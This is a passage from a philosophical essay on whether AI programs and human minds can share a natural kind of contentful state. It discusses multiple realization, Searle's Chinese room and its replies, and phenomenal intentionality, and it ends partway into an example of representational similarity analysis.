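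Kim prefers the second option. He argues that a particular pain gets all its causal powers from the physical state that realizes it. Sciences group things by their causal powers, so if the states that realize human and Martian pains have different powers, a science should put those pains in different groups. There would be a psychology of humans and another of Martians, but no general psychology covering both. All pains would still fall under our concept of pain, as both minerals fall under our concept of jade, but the concept would not pick out a kind.

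We can replace the Martian with a program. Ross and his colleagues found that people kept trusting their ability to spot real suicide notes after learning that their scores were made up. If Kim is right, this finding gives us no reason to expect a program's states to persist too after the evidence for them is discredited. Premise 2 could still be true, since human beliefs might all belong to one kind. But that kind would be a kind of neural state, so premise 3 would be false.

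### Why findings might carry over

According to Block, Fodor replied that the list of things that could be jade is closed, since it includes only jadeite and nephrite, whereas the list of pain's realizers is open, because there could be pains in silicon even if there are none now. Block thinks this makes things worse for Fodor, since an open-ended list looks even less projectible than a closed one. Loewer (2009), in *Why is there Anything Except Physics*, quotes a more cautious remark from 1998, in which Fodor wrote that it would not be very surprising if the higher-level sciences sorted things in ways that cut across the categories of physics, though it might be too soon to tell.

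Kim asks why findings about one realizer should carry over to another. The answer is obvious for money. Gresham's law can hold for both wampum and cheques because people trade with both, and they want much the same things whichever they use. Humans, Martians and programs have no such common element, unless something else makes them alike.

Block suggests that the laws of nature limit how something that does a particular job can be built. Teacups think and talk in Walt Disney's films, but a real thinker would need more structure than a teacup, so Block calls this the Disney Principle. Perhaps nothing entirely liquid or gas can think, and perhaps every thinker has to work either by explicit rules, like a conventional computer program, or by adjustable connections, like a neural network. Natural selection, learning and deliberate design all favour things that do certain jobs, but they can only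 produce what the laws of nature allow. For example, eyes that evolved separately have a good deal in common because few materials let light through without scrambling the information in it.

Some properties still depend on the particular realizer. During the Second World War, pilots in unpressurized planes felt toothache, which US Air Force dentists traced to earlier dental work done without a local anaesthetic. Some people who have lost a hand feel a touch on the cheek as a touch on the missing hand, because adjacent brain areas respond to the two. There is no reason to expect either effect in a creature with different wiring.

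Block contrasts these cases with a discovery of Roger Shepard's. Someone who enjoys an unfamiliar fruit will probably reach for another that looks like it. Shepard found that the probability of treating a new thing like an old one falls off roughly as

g(d) = e^(−kd),

where d measures how different the two things seem to the creature and k is a constant. If g drops to a half at distance 1, it drops to a quarter at distance 2 and an eighth at distance 3. The pattern fits pigeons' responses to colours and people's confusions between Morse code signals. Shepard also showed that a good engineer would build a creature this way, given a few simple assumptions about its needs and surroundings. Block would therefore expect even an all-purpose artificial intelligence to generalize in the same way.

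Block concludes that being a kind is a matter of degree and depends on which properties are in question. People and machines might form one kind for findings about generalization but separate kinds for findings about phantom hands. This is a good reply to Kim because it explains how and why a finding can carry over between different materials. But the explanation depends on how tightly nature restricts the ways of building a thinker, which Block admits nobody knows. Design alone produces only shallow similarities, such as pens not dissolving in their own ink, rather than deep laws.

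### Brass watches and aluminium watches

The debate between Fodor and Kim assumes that multiple realization is common. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* lists several philosophers who doubt this, including William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, and Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (Cao 2022) summarizes Bechtel and Mundale's objection that philosophers describe pain coarsely, so that a person and an octopus both have it, but describe brains finely, so that the two brains look quite different. If philosophers used the same level of detail for both, they would find either that the brains have much in common at the coarse level or that the pains also differ at the fine level.

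Polger and Shapiro add that a physical difference should count only if it changes *how* the system does the job. Pober (2022), in *Reduce Them All*, illustrates this with two watches that have the same arrangement of interchangeable gears, made of brass in one and aluminium in the other. Both watches keep time in the same way, so they are not a case of multiple realization.

These doubts don't necessarily count against thinking machines, even though multiple realization was supposed to allow for them. If a silicon mechanism stood to a brain mechanism as the aluminium watch stands to the brass one, the living and manufactured states would belong to one kind without any multiple realization. Rosenberg (2001) describes a similar idea of Shapiro's, that if all the realizers of a state share some causal feature that enables them to do its job, the state is reducible, however varied the realizers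 are in other ways. Fodor would count that as a defeat, but a defender of premise 3 can accept it, because a shared physical feature is as good a basis for a shared kind as an irreducible psychological one.

### A kind that crosses materials

Temperature has a feature of this sort. People often say that it is the average kinetic energy of molecules, and in a gas of single atoms at equilibrium this is nearly right. The average kinetic energy of an atom is

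⟨E⟩ = (3/2)kT,

where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Each of the three directions in which an atom can move contributes kT/2.

But some systems store energy in other ways. In certain materials, each atom acts as a tiny magnet that has more energy when it points against a surrounding magnetic field, even if it stays where it is. A lecture from National Tsing Hua University works through such a system and tells students to give up the idea that temperature is proportional to the average energy of each part.

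Physicists have a definition that covers both cases, which notes from the University of Mississippi present as the general one:

1/T = ∂S/∂E.

Here E is the system's energy and S is its entropy, which grows with the number of microscopic arrangements open to the system. The equation sets 1/T equal to the rate at which entropy rises as the system gains energy, with volume and similar conditions held fixed. Suppose that losing one unit of energy would lower body A's entropy by 2, and gaining that unit would raise body B's entropy by 3. Moving the unit from A to B would then raise the total entropy by 1. Energy tends to move in whichever direction increases the total, so it flows from A to B. A has the smaller value of 1/T, so it is hotter than B. The flow stops when the two rates are equal.

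For a gas of N single atoms, S equals (3/2)Nk ln E plus terms that don't depend on E. Differentiating with respect to E gives 1/T = 3Nk/2E, and so the familiar E/N = (3/2)kT. For the magnets, suppose there are ten, and each adds one unit of energy when it points against the field. With no energy there is only one arrangement. With one unit there are 10, with two there are 45, with five there are 252, and with six there are only 210. Entropy therefore rises with energy up to five units and then falls, so beyond that point the temperature is negative, which cannot happen in an ordinary gas. The same definition of temperature applies to both systems, although they behave very differently.

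Before anyone had defined entropy, "fast-moving atoms in a gas or suitably arranged magnets in a solid" would have looked as mixed as "jadeite or nephrite". Kim suspected that, even outside psychology, different kinds of system usually need separate reductions. But the systems in this case all share a single property, and it supports predictions. Two bodies at the same temperature exchange no net heat when they touch, whatever they are made of. It doesn't support every prediction, since at room temperature iron is solid and nitrogen is a gas. Supporting some predictions but not others is roughly what Block would expect of a kind.

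Parts of a similar definition already exist for content. The condition for carrying information, that P(food | R) differs from P(food), can apply to a frog's cell or a component in a computer. Shea's conditions also refer to outcomes, feedback and internal processing, but not to neurons. Differences in material therefore do not prevent a general definition.

Checking whether a living thing and a machine share intentionality would be much harder than checking whether they share a temperature. Long before physicists had a general definition of temperature, people could tell whether two bodies were equally hot by putting them in contact and seeing whether either warmed up. A person and a program can exchange sentences, but the sentences might match even if only the person's came from a thought. No accepted instrument measures a state's content, or what it is about, as a thermometer measures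 temperature. And while a body's present condition fixes its temperature, on many theories a state's content also depends on its history.

### Putnam changes his mind

Putnam eventually decided that no such definition was possible. In the 1960s he had compared mental states to the states of a computer program, which can run on many kinds of hardware. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he turned his old argument against this view. Creatures in the same mental state can differ in physical make-up, and he now argued that they can also differ in the program they run. A review in the *London Review of Books* predicted that most readers would take the book as a denunciation of his former theory.

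The argument applies to Marie's belief that Paris is in France. A geographer, a child who learned it from a song, and a creature on another planet who has intercepted our broadcasts may share this belief. They draw different conclusions from it and would give it up for different reasons, so it is hard to name a computational state that they all share. In the Twin Earth case, Oscar1 and Oscar2 can be in the same computational state while one is thinking about H2O and the other about XYZ. A given computational state therefore seems to be neither necessary nor sufficient for a given belief. Putnam still accepted that there are beliefs, and that each one may depend on computational states, but he held that beliefs of the same type have no common nature that a science could specify.

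He also offered a proof that, on a loose enough understanding of "running a program", every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple type. A rock is never in the same physical state twice, so we can pair its successive states with the successive steps of any such program. If running a program involves only this, having the right program can't be what makes something a believer. The usual answer is that the rock's states aren't causally related in the right way. In a real computer, a different input would have led to a different next step, and nothing in the rock corresponds to that. Cao likewise insists that the parts of a functional organization are what they are because of their causal roles in it.

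The Twin Earth argument rules out definitions of content based only on what is inside the thinker. A definition could also include the thinker's surroundings and past, as Millikan's and Shea's theories do. Under these theories, Oscar1's and Oscar2's thoughts can differ in content because the two have dealt with different liquids.

The point about variety is more serious. A defender of shared kinds could deny that the child and the geographer have quite the same belief, but then, as Posłajko warned, perhaps no two people ever share a belief. The defender could also reply that the argument about machines requires only a common nature for *having content*, not for having this particular content. A cold stone and a hot one, for example, both have a temperature. That is true, but a theory of content must also explain what states are about, just as a useful theory of temperature must account for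 how hot things are. So Putnam's argument is a real obstacle to the claim that a program could believe exactly what Marie believes.

Putnam's examples show that some believers lack the properties people usually suggest they all share, but this doesn't prove that believers have nothing in common. Before the discovery of entropy, someone who compared gases, solids and magnets could have argued in the same way that hot things have nothing in common.

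### How much of a brain would a machine have to copy?

If a machine has to reproduce the brain's organization, the difficulty depends on how detailed the copy must be. Cao thinks philosophers have underestimated the detail required. In a well-known thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that give the same outputs for the same inputs, and the person goes on talking as before. Such a chip would have to do more than fire when the neuron would have fired. Neurons also respond to nitric oxide, a gas that spreads through the tissue and not just along the connections between cells. They exchange signals with astrocytes, brain cells that aren't neurons. ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, also serves as a signal. And a neuron's responses change with use, so the chip's responses would have to change in the same way and just as fast.

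Cao argues that what a thing does limits what it can be made of. For example, the brain's pinkish-grey colour has no function, but probably no green material could do everything the brain does. A chip that could do everything a brain cell does might likewise have to be rather like a cell. Simulating the chemistry on a computer would not avoid the problem, because simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation.

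This is a strong argument against an exact functional duplicate of a human brain in silicon, but a much weaker one against content in a machine, because it doesn't show that the fine details matter to content. Coffee changes how adenosine, a relative of ATP, acts on Marie's neurons, which may make her more alert but doesn't change where she thinks Paris is. Cao's doubts are mainly about the whole collection of states that make up a mind in everyday life. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific abilities tested in narrow conditions, and cites artificial networks that reproduce some of the brain's responses fairly well. Cao also quotes Mazviita Chirimuuta's observation that living cells never stop changing while the brain's functions stay much the same, like the spiral of a tornado. If so, the patterns that matter can't depend on every detail, even in one person's brain.

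Smortchkova and Murez, in *Representational Kinds*, offer a way to choose the level, based on David Marr's three levels for describing a system: the task it performs, the procedure and format of representation it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. They argue that a class of mental representations is a natural kind only if its members share properties at more than one of these levels.

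Representations of wombats fail this test because all they have in common is that they are about wombats, and whatever follows from that. Representations of actions do better because they share properties that don't follow from their being about actions. People store them in working memory separately from colours and shapes, with a separate limit on how many they can hold. When people see a hand jump from one side of a body to the other, they perceive it as taking a longer path that a real arm could follow rather than a shorter, impossible one. Seeing an action also engages some of the same neural machinery as performing it.

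Smortchkova and Murez then imagine an artificial system that recognizes actions by looking them up in a huge store of templates, one for every action it has come across. Its states would be about actions, but cognitive scientists wouldn't put them in the same kind as ours, because the procedure is too different. They would if the brain turned out to use a similar method. But the parts don't have to match, because a kind can span the first two levels and have several realizations at the third.

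Researchers can sometimes work out a system's procedure from its behavior. A system that multiplies by repeated addition takes about twice as long over 3 × 6 as over 3 × 3, while a system that uses another method may not. Similar tests could show whether a program whose states are about the same things as ours also uses the same procedure. Even if the tests clearly showed that it doesn't, its states could fall outside the kind that human beliefs form and still belong to a wider kind of states with content. Similarly, the system with the templates has states that are about actions, although they don't belong to our kind of action-representation.

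### Copper, tin and something else

Boyd's account of kinds allows both narrow and wide kinds. Pober uses it to address a weakness in Kim's position. Kim treats human pain and dog pain as different kinds but doesn't explain what makes them both pains, beyond the fact that we apply the same concept to them. Copper is a kind, and so is metal, which also includes tin and aluminium. Rejecting metal as a kind because it is wider than copper would be like accepting species but rejecting genera. Human pain and dog pain could likewise be tight clusters of properties inside a looser one. Pober thinks that each mental kind at the right level of detail matches one physical kind, but not a neural one, because a creature without carbon-based neurons could have a mind that worked like ours.

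Human beliefs and a program's states might belong to one kind, as copper and tin are both metals, or they might only resemble each other, like jadeite and nephrite, two different minerals that are both called jade. Someone who knows that copper conducts electricity has some reason to expect the same of tin. Someone who knows how people revise their beliefs may or may not have a similar reason to expect the same of a program. We would have to examine some programs to find out, because a definition of belief won't settle the question.

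Allen also recommends comparing first and defining later. Chemists could pick out gold and carbon by hardness, colour and density long before they understood atoms. If they had made those properties part of the definition, they would have decided in advance that carbon couldn't come in more than one form. Allen draws three comparisons between people, animals and machines from philosophers' accounts of intentionality.

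- *Does the state control what the system does?* The coil in a thermostat tightens and loosens with the temperature and switches the furnace. The plastic case also expands in the heat, but it doesn't switch anything.
- *Did similar states help the system's ancestors to survive?* When kudu antelope browse on an acacia, the tree gives off ethylene, and acacias downwind respond by making their leaves more poisonous. By this standard the gas is about the danger, although few people think that trees have minds.
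- *Can the system tell how things seem from how they are?* If someone pulls on the thermostat's coil, the thermostat can't tell that the room hasn't changed.

Allen describes low-ranking male vervet monkeys that were less aggressive towards an infant when they could see its mother watching. When she was behind a one-way mirror, she could see them but they couldn't see her, and she later attacked the males that had misbehaved. After a few such experiences, males that came across a one-way mirror spent longer examining the glass than interacting with the infant. They seemed to have grasped that someone might be watching them even when they couldn't see anyone. Allen acknowledges that this evidence is only anecdotal, but it suggests an experiment that researchers could adapt for other species and for machines.

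The first and third comparisons apply to a program unchanged. The second would need a substitute for ancestry, such as the program's training, and Shea's theory already allows learning to play that role. Allen objects to views like Searle's because they imply that nothing an artificial system did could count as evidence that it had intentionality, so no experiment could bear on the question. But Allen doesn't claim that the comparisons will reveal a single kind. Researchers may find that the states they began with are too varied for any useful theory, or that different sciences have good reasons to group them differently.

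## The view that intentionality depends on biology or consciousness

Allen's comparisons concern what a system's states do and where they came from. Some philosophers think a machine could match a person in all these respects and still have no thoughts. On John Searle's view, it might lack whatever physical process in the brain produces thought. On another view, called phenomenal intentionality, it might lack conscious experience. Neither view rules out thinking machines without further premises, although people often assume that both do.

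### The Chinese room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale were writing programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets a badly burned one and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but readers know he didn't, and the programs could fill in gaps like this. Some researchers concluded that the programs understood the stories. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) replied by imagining himself in the computer's place.

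Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing, which he can't read. People outside pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first, and then a third, with rules for handing symbols back. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers. Eventually the answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of the story. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so the program doesn't make it understand the story either.

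The paper's abstract places this thought experiment in a larger argument:

1. Causal features of the brain produce intentionality in humans and animals.
2. Running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality.
3. So the brain doesn't produce intentionality just by running a program.
4. Any mechanism that produces intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's.
5. So nobody could create intentionality artificially just by designing a program. They would have to duplicate the brain's causal powers.

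Searle treats claim 1 as an empirical fact and claim 4 as a trivial consequence of it. He uses the Chinese room to support claim 2. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) divides the case for claim 2 into three axioms: programs are purely formal, or syntactic; human minds have contents, or semantics; and syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it. Suppose the man in the room treats the symbols as chess moves, while someone at the window reads them as predictions about the stock market. Nothing in the symbols makes one reading correct, just as nothing inside Dennett and Haugeland's drink machine settled which coin state Q was about.

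The Chinese Room story is about understanding a language, though, and many things with intentionality don't understand any language. A robot might have a dog's beliefs and desires without understanding any Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support Searle's later conclusions about consciousness and intentionality.

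### Where could the understanding be?

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols and work outdoors. The whole system would then be in him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

In one of the more than two dozen commentaries the journal printed with Searle's paper, Robert Wilensky objected that a system can have abilities that the system it runs on lacks. For example, a program can sort a list even though the computer's hardware may be unable to. A note asking in Chinese whether the reader understood Chinese would get the reply yes, although the man would say no if asked in English. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts how the philosopher David Cole reversed the thought experiment by imagining that each of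 his own neurons is conscious. Even if the neurons thought only in Chinese, they could together make up someone who understands only English.

These cases show that the man's ignorance is poor evidence that the system doesn't understand Chinese. They don't show that it does, and Wilensky didn't claim that they did. Searle's better point is that the systems reply gives no reason to think the system understands except its good answers, and the original question was whether good answers are enough.

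Another reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causal connections to the world. In his commentary, Fodor accepts claim 2 but holds that the right causal links between symbols and things would supply the missing content. Searle responds by imagining that the symbol for egg foo yung, a Chinese omelette, is causally linked to the dish. The man doesn't know about the link, so the symbol still means nothing to him. If he finds out about it, his new thought about egg foo yung gives the symbol its meaning.

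This assumes that a link can supply content only if someone is aware of it. But Marie can think about Paris without knowing which of her neurons fire when she does, or how they came to do so. On Shea's theory, a frog's cell can represent food although the frog knows nothing about correlations. Searle would say that Marie's neurons produce a thought that has content in its own right. Someone who thinks causal links supply content could say the same about the robot's symbols, and the thought experiment doesn't settle which of them is right.

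### The luminous room

Paul and Patricia Churchland attack the third axiom in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), which appeared alongside Searle's article. They say that it begs the question, because classical AI research set out to discover whether syntax with the right structure and connections could produce a mind. To show that the Chinese room doesn't support the axiom, they give a parallel argument about light. In 1864, James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic could have replied that a man waving a magnet in a dark room makes electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so electromagnetic waves can't be enough for light. In fact the magnet's waves are the same kind of thing as light, but their frequency is about 10¹⁵ times too low for anyone to see them.

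Searle replies that the cases aren't alike. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects, which physicists could investigate. Symbols, considered only as symbols, have no effects except to bring about the next step of the program, and he thinks there is nothing left to discover about 0s and 1s. This seems right about a program in the abstract, but a running program is a physical process in which one state causes another. This causal structure distinguishes a computer from Putnam's rock. We can still investigate whether a process with that structure, and with connections to the world, could have content, since neither Searle's axiom nor the story about light settles the question.

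The Churchlands doubted for other reasons that rule-following programs would ever think, and they had more hope for networks of many simple units that operate at once, as in the brain. Searle answered by imagining a gymnasium full of English speakers who each do the work of one unit. Nobody in the gym speaks Chinese, and any computation that a network performs can also run one step at a time, as in the original room. (In a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 students pass numbers around a stadium for four hours and find out the next day that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian.) The Churchlands replied that no single neuron understands English either. They also calculated that a fair simulation of a brain, with 10¹¹ neurons and about 1,000 connections per neuron, would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the population of 10,000 Earths. They saw no guarantee that such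 a crowd would think, but they expected that it would if its connections faithfully copied a brain's.

### Photosynthesis without chlorophyll

Searle leaves open whether nonliving things could think, though claim 4 can sound as if it rules this out. He allows that Martians might have intentionality even if their brains are made of different stuff. He considers this an empirical question, like whether something with a different chemistry from chlorophyll's could carry out photosynthesis. In 1990 he called the question of whether only biological systems can think "up for grabs", but he predicted that intentionality would depend on the brain's biochemistry as much as lactation depends on the body's.

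So Searle doesn't really reject premise 3. He thinks that some unidentified process in the brain produces intentionality, and that other materials may or may not be able to do the same. This is a claim about an undiscovered kind, much like Lycan's proposal, except that neuroscientists rather than psychologists would discover it. Searle rejects only one quick argument for premise 4, which infers that a machine has thoughts from the program it runs.

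In his commentary, John Marshall asked how Searle would know that he had built a mind out of silicon. Searle would need an abstract description of what it had in common with a carbon-based mind, and Marshall thought this gave "the whole game away". Marshall also thought that Searle was too quick to credit dogs and apes with mental states because they have eyes, a nose and skin, and are made of similar stuff to us. The seventeenth-century scholar Marin Mersenne had compared the same animals to clocks.

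The photosynthesis comparison suggests an answer to Marshall. To ask whether photosynthesis needs chlorophyll, chemists must describe it without mentioning chlorophyll, perhaps as the use of light to make sugar from water and carbon dioxide. This description covers different chemistries, as the general definition of temperature covers gases and magnets. But it requires actual light and sugar, so a computer simulation of photosynthesis doesn't fit it. Marshall is right that Searle needs a general description of intentionality, but that description doesn't have to be a program.

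Nobody has such a description, and it is hard to see how to look for one. A chemist can test for sugar, and lactation also produces a substance, as Zenon Pylyshyn, another of the commentators, pointed out. He asked whether Searle expected to detect intentionality by titrating brain tissue. Searle replied that he meant states and processes, not a fluid. That seems fair, but it leaves him with no product to test for.

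The phrase "causal powers equal to the brain's" doesn't help much either. The Churchlands note that a brain also has the power to smell bad when it rots, and that requiring a machine to match every power would be like requiring an aeroplane to lay eggs. Searle must mean the powers relevant to thought, but which powers those are is the question in dispute. As an example of progress, the Churchlands cite an artificial retina that Carver Mead and his colleagues built at the California Institute of Technology. It contains no neurochemicals, but responds to real light with an output much like that of a cat's retina. The Churchlands accept that it doesn't see anything. It shows that a different material can do one part of the brain's work, but leaves open whether a different material can support aboutness.

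### One neuron at a time

Pylyshyn also used the thought experiment in which chips gradually replace a person's neurons. If intentionality depended on the material, he argued, the person would go on talking exactly as before but would eventually stop meaning anything by it. Her words would become noises that circuits caused her to make. He found this astonishing and asked what the right kind of material was supposed to be, since one could simulate cells, proteins or atoms using the "wrong" kind.

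Searle replied that he had never tried to prove that chips couldn't have intentionality. He said surgeons might one day repair a damaged brain with silicon, and whether this restored the basis of intentionality would be an empirical question. He gave a similar answer to John Haugeland, who imagined a woman whose neurons are coated so that they can't fire. A tiny demon stimulates each neuron as if the others had fired. Searle said that if the demon reproduced the right causes, it would also reproduce the intentionality. So for Searle, intentionality depends on what happens in the brain rather than what the brain is made of.

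But Pylyshyn's patient would be hard to test. By hypothesis the chips keep her speech the same, so she would say she still meant her words whether or not she did. Searle advises readers always to take the first-person point of view, but the researchers have only her reports. They could tell whether she still meant her words if they already knew which process produces intentionality and could check whether the chips carried it out. The test Searle has in mind therefore couldn't help anyone discover the natural kind.

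Several commentators, including Marshall and Marvin Minsky, suggested that future science might group our beliefs with other natural phenomena in a larger kind. Searle replied that this wouldn't matter, because under our *present* concept of belief, people have beliefs and thermostats don't. This reply fits badly with the photosynthesis comparison. If the nature of intentionality is still unknown, we can't rely on our present concept to determine what has it, any more than people in 1750 could rely on their concept of water to determine what water was. Searle may well be right about thermostats, but that doesn't settle whether more complicated systems have beliefs.

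### What structure leaves out

The philosopher Grover Maxwell agreed with Searle and went further. He argued that physics describes how events are causally connected, but not what they are in themselves, so even a complete neuroscience would give us only the structure of the brain's causal network. Maxwell proposed that some events in that network are our thoughts and sensations, and that we know what these events are in themselves because we have them. In his view, a thinking machine would have to contain such events, and nobody had any idea how to achieve this. He doubted that simply assembling neurons out of protoplasm would help, and thought progress might require a revolution in physics.

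If Maxwell is right, intentionality could be a real kind that ordinary research can't identify. Marshall wanted a general description of what a silicon mind and a human mind share, but a description of their structure would leave out what makes them minds. Maxwell's view makes premise 3 very hard to support, because we compare brains and machines by their structure. The premise could still be true, since for all anyone knows the events in a chip are of the right sort.

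In a more cautious reply, Searle compared mental states to the elasticity of a car tyre, which comes from the tyre's microscopic structure although no single electron is elastic. This comparison is more favourable to the idea that living and artificial systems could share a kind, because different materials can be elastic and engineers can explain why.

### Consciousness as the source

Wilensky thought that Searle's thought experiment had nothing to do with intentionality. He imagined the man in the room following a program that simulates someone with undirected anxiety, a mood that isn't about anything. It is as hard to believe that the man or the room feels anxious as it is to believe that either understands Chinese. Wilensky added that it bothers people little to hear that a computer knows something, more to hear that it believes something, and much more to hear that it feels hate or pain.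 He concluded that people find it hard to attribute subjective experience, rather than intentionality, to machines. Searle agreed that he could have used pains or tickles in the example.

One could accept Wilensky's observation but draw the opposite conclusion, that content is hard to find in the room because it comes from experience. Phenomenal intentionality is aboutness that a state has because of what it is like to be in that state. In *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, Kriegel contrasts it with theories on which intentionality first appeared when some states began to track others, and then spread to words, paintings and traffic signs. Kriegel proposes instead that intentionality first appeared with a certain kind of experience, and that everything else that has it gets it from that kind of experience.

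Kriegel and Mendelovici start from conscious examples, and this approach uses those examples to fix what "intentionality" refers to. Consciousness might only accompany the aboutness of the examples, as it might with Marie's thought at the train window, so the theory needs an argument that consciousness is the source of that aboutness.

Kriegel reports an argument from Charles Siewert. If Marie has a visual experience of something square and nothing around her is square, her experience is inaccurate without anyone having to interpret it. Another argument concerns a brain in a vat that is physically identical to Marie's throughout its life and receives the same signals. Kriegel finds it intuitive that the brain's mental life would match Marie's in content, and that it would do so because some of their experiences were the same.

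Anyone who accepts Putnam's verdict on Twin Earth will doubt that Marie's thoughts and those of the brain in the vat match completely. The two may share only what Putnam's two Oscars share, perhaps the idea of a city with a certain look and reputation. If so, something other than experience must make Marie's thought a thought about *Paris*.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three strengths of the theory:

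- *Weak:* some intentional states have their content because of consciousness.
- *Moderate:* all intentional states either have their content because of consciousness or get it at least partly from states that do.
- *Strong:* all intentional states have their content because of consciousness, and there is no other kind.

The weak version doesn't threaten premise 3, because it allows other states to have content unrelated to consciousness. The moderate version, which most defenders accept, does threaten the premise if machines have no experiences.

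### What does Marie believe while she sleeps?

Marie doesn't seem to stop believing that Paris is in France when she falls into a dreamless sleep. Piccinini calls phenomenal intentionality a nonstarter as a general theory because so much intentionality is unconscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia surveys several replies from the theory's defenders, which have different implications for S, the state in a ticket-selling program that has no experiences.

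Searle holds that an unconscious belief is a disposition to have a conscious thought, and gets its content from that thought. S never leads to a conscious thought in the program, so it has no content of this sort. Terence Horgan and John Tienson say that unconscious states get their content from their functional relations to conscious ones. S has such relations only to the experiences of the program's users, which would make it more like the text of an encyclopedia.

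Kriegel proposes instead that unconscious states have the content that an ideally rational interpreter would assign to them, and that the relevant experiences are the interpreter's. But this interpreter might well assign S the content that Paris is in France. S and Marie's sleeping belief would then have content in the same way, though neither would have it originally. Mendelovici denies that sleeping beliefs have any intentionality. On her view too, S may have the same status as Marie's belief while Marie sleeps, since neither is about Paris.

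Mendelovici's answer is consistent, but if someone wakes Marie and asks where Paris is, she gets it right, and something that was in her all night must explain this. Mendelovici could say, much as Horowitz does, that it was a state with causes and effects but no content. The drawback is that content would then be unnecessary for explaining a good deal of what people do. Kriegel's answer keeps the ordinary view that Marie has beliefs while she sleeps, but it makes machines harder to exclude.

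States in early vision raise the same problem, because people aren't aware of them even when awake. Horgan, Tienson and Kriegel allow that at least some unconscious processing has content, while Searle and Mendelovici deny this. Mendelovici, Bourget and a few others add that some early visual states might involve experiences we are unaware of. If so, those states would not be counterexamples to the theory, but someone could equally suggest that a program has unnoticed experiences.

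The theory leaves two other ways for a machine to qualify. As the Stanford Encyclopedia states it, the theory covers only actual intentional states, and allows that there could have been others with no connection to consciousness. *Consciousness is underived intentionality* (Bourget, 2010) defends a stricter claim, that every *possible* state with original intentionality is conscious. Even this doesn't exclude conscious machines. If consciousness consists in some form of tracking, as the encyclopedia notes it might, a machine with the right sort of tracking would have both consciousness and content.

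### Could intentionality be basic?

Dale Jacquette held that intentionality is primitive, meaning it can't be explained in terms of anything more basic, including consciousness. Searle had come close to this in 1979, when he wrote that any analysis of intentionality would have to use intentional notions. But he still thought that the brain causes intentionality and that scientists could discover how, which is a different task from saying what intentionality is in simpler terms.

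A primitive property can still be a natural kind. Electric charge, one of Lewis's examples of a natural property, may not consist in anything simpler, but physicists can tell which particles have it because it affects how they move. If intentionality were like this, researchers would need to find laws that connect it to other properties before they could tell whether a machine had it. Jacquette's view rules out defining intentionality in terms of information or function, but it doesn't by itself imply that only living things can have intentionality.

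### The role of life

The strongest case against premise 3 combines a claim about content with a claim about consciousness:

1. Only conscious systems have states with original content.
2. Only living systems are conscious.

If original content requires consciousness, and consciousness requires life, then no machine without life has states with original content. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality argue for something like the first claim, but many of them have no special view about life. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues for something like the second. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness. Seth thinks consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He considers conscious AI unlikely on present trajectories, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living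 thing.

Seth made a related case in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, which won a Berggruen essay prize in 2025. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* quotes his view that consciousness is "more likely a property of life than of computation". One reason it gives is that some neurons interact with the body's metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism too. Like Cao's point about nitric oxide, this concerns exact copies. A further argument is needed to show that consciousness depends on metabolism, and another to show that content does. Someone who thinks a frog's cell can represent food without any conscious experience could accept everything Seth says about consciousness and still accept premise 3.

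Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, considers Seth's position indispensable for a balanced science of AI consciousness, but objects that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. If consciousness depends on a property that nonliving things could also have, the relevant kind includes more than living things. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, cites hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and unexpected abilities in very simple systems as reasons to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what can be conscious.

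Hybrids could also allow a kind to have both living and manufactured members even if premise 3 were false and every thinker needed living tissue. If engineers grew neurons in a dish and connected them to a robot, and the result had thoughts, it would be a manufactured system with living parts. An ordinary computer would still not belong to the kind.

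## Measured similarities between brains and artificial networks

An ordinary computer contains no living tissue, but some of its states may be organised like those of a brain. If living and artificial systems share a kind of state that has content, this organisation is one candidate for what those states have in common. To measure the similarity, neuroscientists present people and artificial networks with the same pictures or sentences, record the resulting activity, and calculate how closely the two sets of responses match.

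### Comparing differences

A brain scan records activity in thousands of small blocks of tissue, called voxels. No voxel corresponds to any particular unit in an artificial network, so researchers can't compare their activity directly. In representational similarity analysis, they instead measure how differently the brain responds to each pair of stimuli, do the same for the network, and correlate the two sets of measurements.

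Suppose the stimuli are photographs of a cat, a dog, a car and a bus. For simplicity, suppose a brain area responds to each with a single number, 0 for the cat, 1 for the dog, 5 for the car and 6 for the bus. Network A has one unit, which gives 0, 2, 4 and 6. Network B has two units, which give (0, 0), (0, 3), (4, 0) and (4, 3), so the difference between its responses to two photographs is the straight-line distance between two points.

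| Pair | Brain area | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cat and car | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Cat and bus | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Dog and car | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Dog and bus | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Car and bus | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The correlation between two lists a and b is

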